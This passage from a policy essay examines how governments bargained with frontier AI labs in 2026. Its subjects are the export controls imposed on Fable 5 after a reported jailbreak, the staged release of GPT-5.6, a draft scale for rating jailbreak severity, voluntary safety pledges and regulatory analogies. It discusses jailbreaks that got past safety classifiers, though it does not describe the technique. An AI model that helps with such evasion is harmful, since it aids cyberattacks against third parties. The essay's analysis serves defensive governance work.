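The administration's stated reason was that hostile actors might jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. Anthropic disputes how much the Amazon report revealed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. If that is right, a foreign attacker could have got the same help from a Chinese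 model while Fable 5 was offline.

Anthropic was measuring the harm in what the jailbreak had produced, but an official could reasonably have worried that a model whose safeguards had failed once might fail again on something worse. Anthropic replies that the jailbreak got only into a safety margin, which Anthropic had created by setting Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is good evidence if Anthropic has summarized CAISI's view fairly, but officials didn't have those results when they had to decide whether to act.

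In the talks that followed, the government was in the stronger position. Anthropic had recently filed for a share listing, and investors could see that officials were able to switch off its best models. But the government had a reason to settle, because its own agencies wanted to use Mythos 5 for defense. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore that model for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

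Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so ordinary users bear some of the cost. The company made four commitments as well:

1. Early access: government partners can test models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic will assign technical staff to help.
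2. Information sharing: Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, give them the new safeguards to test, and show them its threat reports before publication.
3. Joint research: Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
4. A common standard: Anthropic will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

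Anthropic didn't specify how much computing power it would provide, how long its commitments would last or what would happen if it broke them. By its own account, the commitments combine existing work with new proposals, and it had been giving government testers early access to models for nearly two years. So it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the order that it could not have got by asking. Anthropic also used the announcement to request strong regulation in return, applied equally to every frontier developer.

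### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI negotiated with the government before launching GPT-5.6, and had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of partners, because the model had what one source called "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

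The preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that it had 20 initial partners and quotes Altman telling staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI described the procedure more mildly to Fortune, saying that it sent officials the names of customers and they gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In OpenAI's own tests on two web browsers, the most capable version found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, so the company placed it below its "critical" level of cyber risk.

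CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had accepted a short delay and given the government a say over its first customers, and in return it avoided a binding order. Altman called the process "very productive" on television. But OpenAI had also written in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses.

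The two sides still disagree about what the government did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had given OpenAI a "green light", and includes a White House official's response that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The White House also said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark about customer-by-customer approval, or with sources' claim that Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reported.

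The White House was probably right about the law, since the June order created no duty to wait for permission. But OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department force a rival's two best models off the market, and had good reason to think that refusing a request would be risky. The denial also makes the government's role harder to challenge, because a company facing a long delay, or a customer kept off the list, has nothing to appeal if officials never made a decision. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes the result as an informal licensing system with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries".

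Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, according to Forlini. By then, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati had described a "new normal" for companies about to release their most advanced models, and growing industry confusion about what the government wanted to review.

### How fast, and how evenly?

Dealing with companies individually was fast. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, and officials and OpenAI moved GPT-5.6 from a limited preview to general release in about two weeks. Congress couldn't have done either that quickly, which supports Cowen's case for informal bargaining.

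But a mistaken order takes effect as quickly as a sound one, and the courts can't review it that fast. The Washington appeals court expedited Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon and still took 200 days to rule. If Anthropic had sued over the export controls and the case had taken as long, the ruling would have come at the end of December, almost six months after the models were back. A company in that position will usually settle, whether or not it thinks the order is lawful.

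The parties also settled faster when they lost more by waiting, as Muthoo's account of bargaining would predict. Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 at all during the export controls, and OpenAI was holding back a finished product from most of its customers. Both release disputes ended within three weeks. In the Pentagon dispute, the military could use other suppliers and Anthropic could sell to almost everyone else, so both could keep disagreeing for most of the year.

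The government sent OpenAI a request before its launch but gave Anthropic a binding order after its launch. The models' capabilities don't explain the difference well, because GPT-5.6 seemed to lag only slightly behind Mythos 5, and officials worried about both for the same reason. Officials may have learned from the Fable episode to raise their concerns earlier. OpenAI had also kept them informed about its model, though Anthropic says it too had worked closely with the government for weeks while officials developed the June order. A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic was suing the administration and had reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 when asked. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but if Wiblin is right about their contracts, the Pentagon had also treated the two companies differently.

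Different parts of the government treated Anthropic differently. On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed that the company was a supply chain risk (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Three weeks later the administration allowed federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Neither decision was necessarily wrong, because in effect the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse too much, while the Commerce Department feared that it would refuse too little. A company can't easily satisfy both, and a government that wants to bargain well has to decide which concern matters more. Foreign ministries exist partly to settle such conflicts before talks with other states begin.

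### A scale for jailbreaks

Much of the June dispute was about how serious one jailbreak was. The two sides had no agreed way to judge this, so they took weeks to settle the question, and in the meantime Anthropic, its customers and American cyber defenders lost the use of a model. Biden's revoked order had required companies to report safety-test results, including their models' weaknesses to jailbreaks, according to Axios, but it set no common scale for judging those weaknesses either.

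Anthropic has since published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from 0, which is merely informational, to 4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four factors:

| Factor | What it measures | What earns a high score |
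|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different attacks the same technique helps with | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It is already public |

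The reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may later raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak 0, whatever its scores on the other factors.

This makes severity depend on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but the same finding today would give them nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

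By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, so the jailbreak that led to the export controls would presumably rate 0 on the company's scale. This is a reason for some caution about the scale, which Anthropic wrote just after the government had shut down its models and which gives decisive weight to the factor on which the company's own case was strongest. An official who feared that the technique might later unlock something worse would want to consider its breadth, but a jailbreak that rates 0 is not scored on breadth. The power to raise a rating partly makes up for this, but using it requires the kind of judgment on which the two sides disagreed in June.

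The basic idea still seems right. Taking a model off the market makes little sense if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, and comparing the model with others is a fair way to find out whether they can. But someone has to run the comparison, and Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to review the Amazon report. Even with an agreed scale, officials might have wanted a short pause while they checked. They could check faster with their own testers and a ready set of older models for comparison, which CAISI could probably maintain if it had the staff.

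The draft also leaves out what a government should do at each severity level. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but no rating would require an export control or rule one out. Unless officials commit to a response for each level, a lab could show that a jailbreak scored 0 and still lose its best model for 19 days.

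## Do joint commitments by several companies work better?

A joint commitment is a pledge that several companies make to a government on the same terms. It appeals to a company that worries about making concessions alone. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to switch off two of its models while its competitors kept selling theirs. If every lab makes the same promise, each loses less business by keeping it, because customers can't switch to a rival that promised nothing.

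Joint commitments also help officials, who can negotiate one text in a single round of talks, which matters to an office as small as CAISI. They also make favouritism easier to spot. When the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order, outsiders could only guess at the reason, but anyone can compare how the government treats two companies under the same published commitment.

But a voluntary joint commitment can be no stricter than the least willing signer will accept. Suppose officials want three labs to delay new models for outside testing. If each lab expects its rivals to keep releasing, the labs will accept delays of at most 40, 20 and 5 days. If each knows that the others will wait just as long, they will accept at most 60, 45 and 30. Separate deals then produce an average delay of about 22 days, while a joint commitment produces a delay of 30 days at every lab. But if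 the third lab thinks the testing is pointless and will never accept more than 5 days, a joint commitment produces a delay of only 5 days at every lab, and separate deals work better. Officials could leave that lab out, but then the other two would again face a rival that doesn't wait.

A joint commitment therefore works better than separate ones when companies hold back mainly because they fear what their competitors will do, but it helps much less when they object to the measure itself.

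### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration got seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, to sign eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models' weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until laws covering the same issues took effect.

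The White House changed the scope of the commitments to suit the second group of companies. The July version covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so it would not have applied to any model from a smaller company that never caught up with the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered these for each of the 16 companies, using evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with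 13%.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no credit. This matters most for the protection of model weights, because a company has good reason to keep its defences secret. The average there was 23% (the study's abstract gives 17%), and eleven companies scored zero. Other scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and many passed without doing anything.

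The study also can't show that the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had to do that anyway to sell the models. The pledge also called for sharing information with the government, but only OpenAI and Anthropic passed on that question, because each had signed its own testing agreement with the AI Safety Institute.

Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that the public can check and that target particular companies or one part of the industry. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the largest developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Part of that gap probably reflects how well the text fit each company's business, since a company that mostly builds products on other firms' models has few weights to protect. Writing one text for a handful of frontier labs would avoid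 much of this problem, which is a reason to keep the list of signers short.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable and how they would stay below that level. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Each company had to publish its approach in a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

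A promise to publish a document is about the easiest kind to check, and eight of the 20 signers didn't keep it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the eight included all three Chinese signers, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai.

The twelve published frameworks commit their companies to rather little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is severe for such a young industry, but a company that adopted the best practice on each criterion from across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so the signers could have agreed on a much tougher text without inventing anything.

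Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several also measure risk relative to what competitors have already released. That is reasonable for a single company, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is on sale. But if every company reasons this way, one company's lapse lowers the standard for all of them.

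Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu also checked whether the companies' own accounts of the revisions disclosed each important change. The accounts did not make clear what had changed and in which direction for 64% of these changes, and did not mention 30% even vaguely. Weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

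An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually checked about a third of the entries, and no second person coded them independently. The rules count a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. These choices could shift the figures, but only large errors would reverse a three-to-one ratio. Some of the weakening may be sensible, because companies learn which tests are worth running. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing which commitments changed.

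The companies that signed the Seoul commitments were not accountable to anyone for keeping them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the labs write the commitments, choose how to measure success and revise the terms on their own. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers, who could at least establish whether a company follows its own framework. When that paper came out, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had already promised to commission such reviews.

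### The White House Accord

Outside review became part of a joint commitment on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a text at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Trump published the text as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, are not among the six.

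The companies agreed to four steps, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls: each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into computer systems.
2. Internal team: a group inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
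3. Outside auditor: an independent auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. Board committee: independent directors oversee the process and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way to enforce it. The text does include the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but Trump still opposed federal legislation, and on the same day he promised never to stifle AI's growth.

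In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They also quote Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only liability and regulation will work, because the public suffers the consequences when a lab takes too much risk. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a promising route to self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

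On either view, the accord has a weakness. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so a lab with undemanding controls would pass as long as they worked. The auditor also reports to the board, so the government may learn nothing new. Anthropic's separate commitments of June 2026 go further on this point by giving government testers early access to certain models.

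The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the White House task force and agreed on some, which Stan sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
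| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board review is also a weaker commitment than the rest, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting by its deadline. Still, these terms are more definite than anything in the 2023 commitments, and the companies agreed to them within about two months of signing.

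Signing the same accord doesn't guarantee companies equal treatment, because officials have so much discretion over matters outside it. Jay Clayton chairs the task force, and one of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who insisted that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk. Anthropic made the same promises in the accord as Google and Meta, but it has to discuss them with Michael, whose department is fighting it in court.

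### The Paris Call

Nine governments and nine companies signed a second text, the Paris Call, on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord, and neither text covers all the leading labs.

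The Paris Call includes some firm promises. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having a way to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later adds "as appropriate". The signers see value in sharing information about serious incidents and in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no deadlines, don't define a serious incident and don't name a level of risk at which a company has to use its off switch. The Seoul commitments at least included a promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company couldn't control.

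The passage on open-weight models shows how the choice of signers affects a text. In it, developers acknowledge both the danger of people stripping out a model's safeguards and the importance of preserving the benefits of open models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Mistral, which publishes them, would have been very unlikely to sign anything that restricted them. Leaving those companies out might have produced a stronger text, but it would have excluded those best placed to deal with the problem.

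### Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

None of the accord's four steps limits how fast a company develops its models, although several of the same companies had been discussing such limits earlier in September. After an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of the dangers of AI, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to slow down, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

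Each company can admit evaluators on its own. A shared slowdown is legally riskier, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. To customers, labs that agree to delay better models look a lot like carmakers that agree to build fewer cars. Courts condemn some agreements without asking whether they did any good, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Companies that can't predict which approach a court will take may decide not to talk at all.

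Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver from the government. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including those two remarks.

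The remarks are ambiguous evidence of a conspiracy. Amodei's request for permission to coordinate suggests that the companies had not yet done so. Altman may have meant only that OpenAI would do its own safety work regardless. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and companies can all announce that they favour a slower pace without having agreed on one. But the case gives every lab's lawyers a reason to discourage similar public statements.

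Specialists disagree about whether the companies need a waiver:

- Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the fear of antitrust action may prevent even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing.
- An essay in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, which would need no new law.
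- The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too propose a way to structure safety talks.

It is reasonable to suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and a slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position. The proposal could still be right, but this is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set its terms. Guidance on testing and information sharing seems worth having soon, because such work poses little threat to customers. A general waiver allowing companies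 to coordinate on pace would be much easier to abuse.

The hardest case is a pause that depends on what rivals do. An essay in Lawfare on coordinated pauses quotes one leading company's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. To verify this, competitors would have to learn about each other's training plans, the kind of exchange that antitrust law discourages. A government could act as go-between. Each lab would show its plans to officials, who would tell the others only whether it was complying. The officials would need to know each lab well enough to tell a real pause from a fake one.

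An industry body could serve some of the same purposes. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority works under a federal regulator and can fine or expel its members. Without such powers, an AI industry body would amount to another voluntary pledge.

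### When does a voluntary pledge bind?

Reputation is most likely to hold a company to a promise when the promise is specific and somebody would notice if the company broke it. Anthropic gave METR access about a month after promising evaluators employee-level access, and anyone could have seen if it hadn't. A company that quietly drops a sentence from a long safety framework risks little embarrassment, because hardly anyone compares the versions.

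The government could make a pledge a condition of its contracts. It hasn't announced any such condition for the accord, although the Pentagon has shown that it will push a supplier hard over terms it cares about. A contract condition would also affect the signers unequally, since a company with few federal customers has little to lose. And if officials were free to decide which breaches to punish, they could use the accord to single out one company.

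Outside shareholders can turn a company's moral promise into something closer to a legal one, because they can sue if it misled them about its safety measures. Duball notes that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share listing. But shareholders would need a statement definite enough to be false, such as a claim that the company hired an auditor by 31 December, rather than a phrase like "robust internal controls", which could describe almost anything. Selling shares also creates pressure against keeping safety promises. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, count the profit motive among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and report that OpenAI put off its own listing while it continued its safety work.

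The threat of a law may be the strongest pressure, because a company that expects a rule gains less by resisting it in the meantime. That threat was weak when the companies signed the accord. The president opposed legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Amodei wants a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists the voluntary steps Anthropic has already taken to follow them.

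California has begun to enforce companies' promises and can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The fine is trivial to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a public finding that it broke its word might matter. The law also gives companies a reason to replace precise commitments, which they could be fined for breaking, with vague ones, and Zhu's results suggest that many readers wouldn't hear about the change.

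## How do regulators of banks, reactors, aircraft and medicines know each company?

Regulators in several older industries know individual companies very well without having negotiated for that knowledge. Examiners work inside the largest American banks, and inspectors walk around every nuclear power plant, because the law gives them the right to be there. If general law can do this for banks and reactors, a government may not need a deal with a frontier lab to know it well. Aircraft makers and drug companies are also useful comparisons because their regulators rely heavily on evidence the companies produce.

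### Examiners inside the banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps staff on site continuously at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institutions*. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each large bank it supervises. The team meets managers regularly, reads the bank's internal risk reports and carries out its own examinations. In some examinations, officials put the same questions to several banks at once to see which one is unusual, a comparison that a testing agreement with a single AI lab can't provide.

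The examiners use what they learn to rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six things: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. The ratings are confidential, partly because news of a bad one could start a run on the bank. A government that rated labs on how well they protect their model weights would have a similar reason to keep its ratings secret, since a low score would be useful to thieves.

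Examiners who want a bank to fix something send it a "matter requiring attention", or in urgent cases a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the bank is slow, they can lower its rating, get its board to sign an informal agreement, or move to a formal order, which is normally public. In 2018 the Federal Reserve used such an order to bar Wells Fargo from growing, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap lasted until 2025.

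Wells Fargo consented to that order, so it was in a sense a company-specific deal. But the law allows regulators to impose an order on a bank that refuses to sign. In bargaining terms, this law had made the bank's outside option, refusing to sign, unattractive before talks began. No such law supports the labs' testing agreements with CAISI.

The largest banks must also file plans, often called living wills, explaining how they could fail without a public rescue like those of 2008. Regulators can send back a plan they don't find credible. No federal law requires a frontier lab to explain what would happen to its model weights, or to the agencies that use its models, if it ran out of money.

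### What the examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took large deposits from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and the companies began to draw down their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, when it expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion.

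Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a frank review of its own supervision, along with more than two dozen documents that it normally keeps confidential. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, examiners had 31 supervisory findings open at the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Yet they had rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, and they didn't lower any of the bank's ratings until August 2022.

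The bank's rapid growth was part of the trouble. Its assets rose from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. In early 2021, a new team of 20 examiners took over from a team of about eight who were used to smaller banks. By November, the new team had sent the bank six findings about its liquidity. It also considered lowering the bank's governance rating, but the bank had received good marks only months earlier, and staff wanted more evidence before reversing them.

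The bank's own stress test at the end of August 2022 showed that in a crisis it would be about $18 billion short of cash within 30 days. In October its managers made the bank look safer by changing two assumptions in the test, which cut the cash it appeared to need by about $13 billion without raising any. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that supervisors knew about the change and planned to assess it the following year. Frontier labs also design many of the tests outsiders use to judge them, so an official who sees a result improve needs to know whether the lab changed the model or the test.

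The supervisors eventually decided on an informal agreement committing the bank to fix its risk management. They spent more than seven months preparing it, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Frontier AI develops faster than that; Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos Preview.

The examiners also focused on the wrong risks. Of the 31 open findings listed by the Federal Reserve, thirteen concern computer systems and data, six concern liquidity and only one concerns interest rates. Supervisors issued that one in November 2022, less than four months before the failure. Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, concluded in a July 2026 speech that "more findings do not equal better supervision".

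### Why didn't they act?

The 2023 review partly blamed a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and the way the Federal Reserve applied it. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. In 2021, for instance, staff warned the bank to expect an agreement on its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

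A second review, which the consulting firm Starling wrote and Bowman summarized in September 2026, rejects this explanation. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Liezel Once, 2026) reports its findings that staff knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, that examiners thought doing nothing was personally safer than risking a mistake, and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Bowman said that the 2018 law did not cause the delays, and pointed out that Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision when the rules were relaxed, had left in October 2021.

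Quarles's departure is weak evidence, because staff who have learned to expect resistance don't forget it when one official leaves. Outsiders also can't check Starling's work, because the Federal Reserve hasn't released the full report. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June, senators wrote that the firm "appears to be deeply connected" to Quarles. But the two reviews agree that officials with full legal access had seen serious problems and waited, and this is the point that matters most for frontier AI. Examiners at an AI lab would probably need someone with clear authority to act, and some protection if they raised a false alarm.

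The Federal Reserve now requires examiners to send senior officials monthly reports on unresolved concerns (Times of Oman 2026, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*). It has also cut its supervision division by about 30% and plans to raise the size at which tougher standards apply to banks (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp rise since 2024 (Campbell 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). The banks may have improved, but the Federal Reserve also changed the rating system. Even when a statute keeps officials inside a company for decades, how closely they examine it still depends on who leads the regulator.

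### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. According to the NRC, an inspector visits the control room each morning, learns the plant's condition from its operators and attends the meeting where managers plan the day. Inspectors also read the operators' logbooks and watch them carry out procedures.

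To prevent friendships, the NRC forbids its inspectors to socialize with plant employees, even though the inspectors live in the community around the plant. It also limits them to seven years at any one site, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Resident Inspectors Chosen for New Vogtle Units* (2019). A ban on socializing would be harder to enforce in AI research, a small field where some of METR's own staff have close ties to people at the labs, but a time limit would be easy to copy.

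The inspectors' right to enter comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as the NRC explains. The NRC's predecessor first tried out resident inspectors in a pilot program that began in 1974. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* recounts that 20 inspectors were working at plants in 1978, and that the accident at Three Mile Island the following year sped up the expansion. By 1981 every operating site had one. The Act's broad power to inspect could therefore support a program that its drafters hadn't planned 20 years earlier. This should somewhat reassure people who worry that any AI law will soon be out of date, though reactors changed much less in those 20 years than AI models do in two.

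Each plant also has its own licence, with limits that suit its design. If a backup generator breaks down, the licence may give the owner a set number of days to repair it before the reactor has to shut down. An owner who wants different terms has to apply for an amendment. The NRC publishes the request, and people the change would affect can ask for a hearing. Engineers for the owner and the NRC may argue over the terms at length, but outsiders can generally find out what they are. The framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House has kept private, gives outsiders no similar access.

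The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After Three Mile Island, the companies that run the plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The companies have a strong reason to take the inspections seriously, because an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. The institute keeps its assessments confidential, so people can speak fairly openly. The plants' insurer has used the assessments in setting premiums.

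Like nuclear companies, frontier labs have some shared interest in avoiding a disaster. But each signer of the White House Accord will hire its own auditor, so nobody is responsible for comparing the companies. Nuclear companies also know that the NRC can shut down a plant if their own system fails.

*From Principles to Rules* suggests that some regulators might work permanently in AI developers' offices. A resident inspector could attend launch meetings and see the internal use and monitoring that CAISI's tests miss. But much of a nuclear inspector's job is to notice when a plant departs from the normal state its designers have described in detail. Nobody has an equally good description of how a new AI model normally behaves.

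### When the manufacturer checks its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and many of the people who understand the design best work for the manufacturer. The FAA therefore lets selected employees of the manufacturer do part of the certification on its behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. This arrangement works only if the company tells the FAA which parts of the design deserve a closer look.

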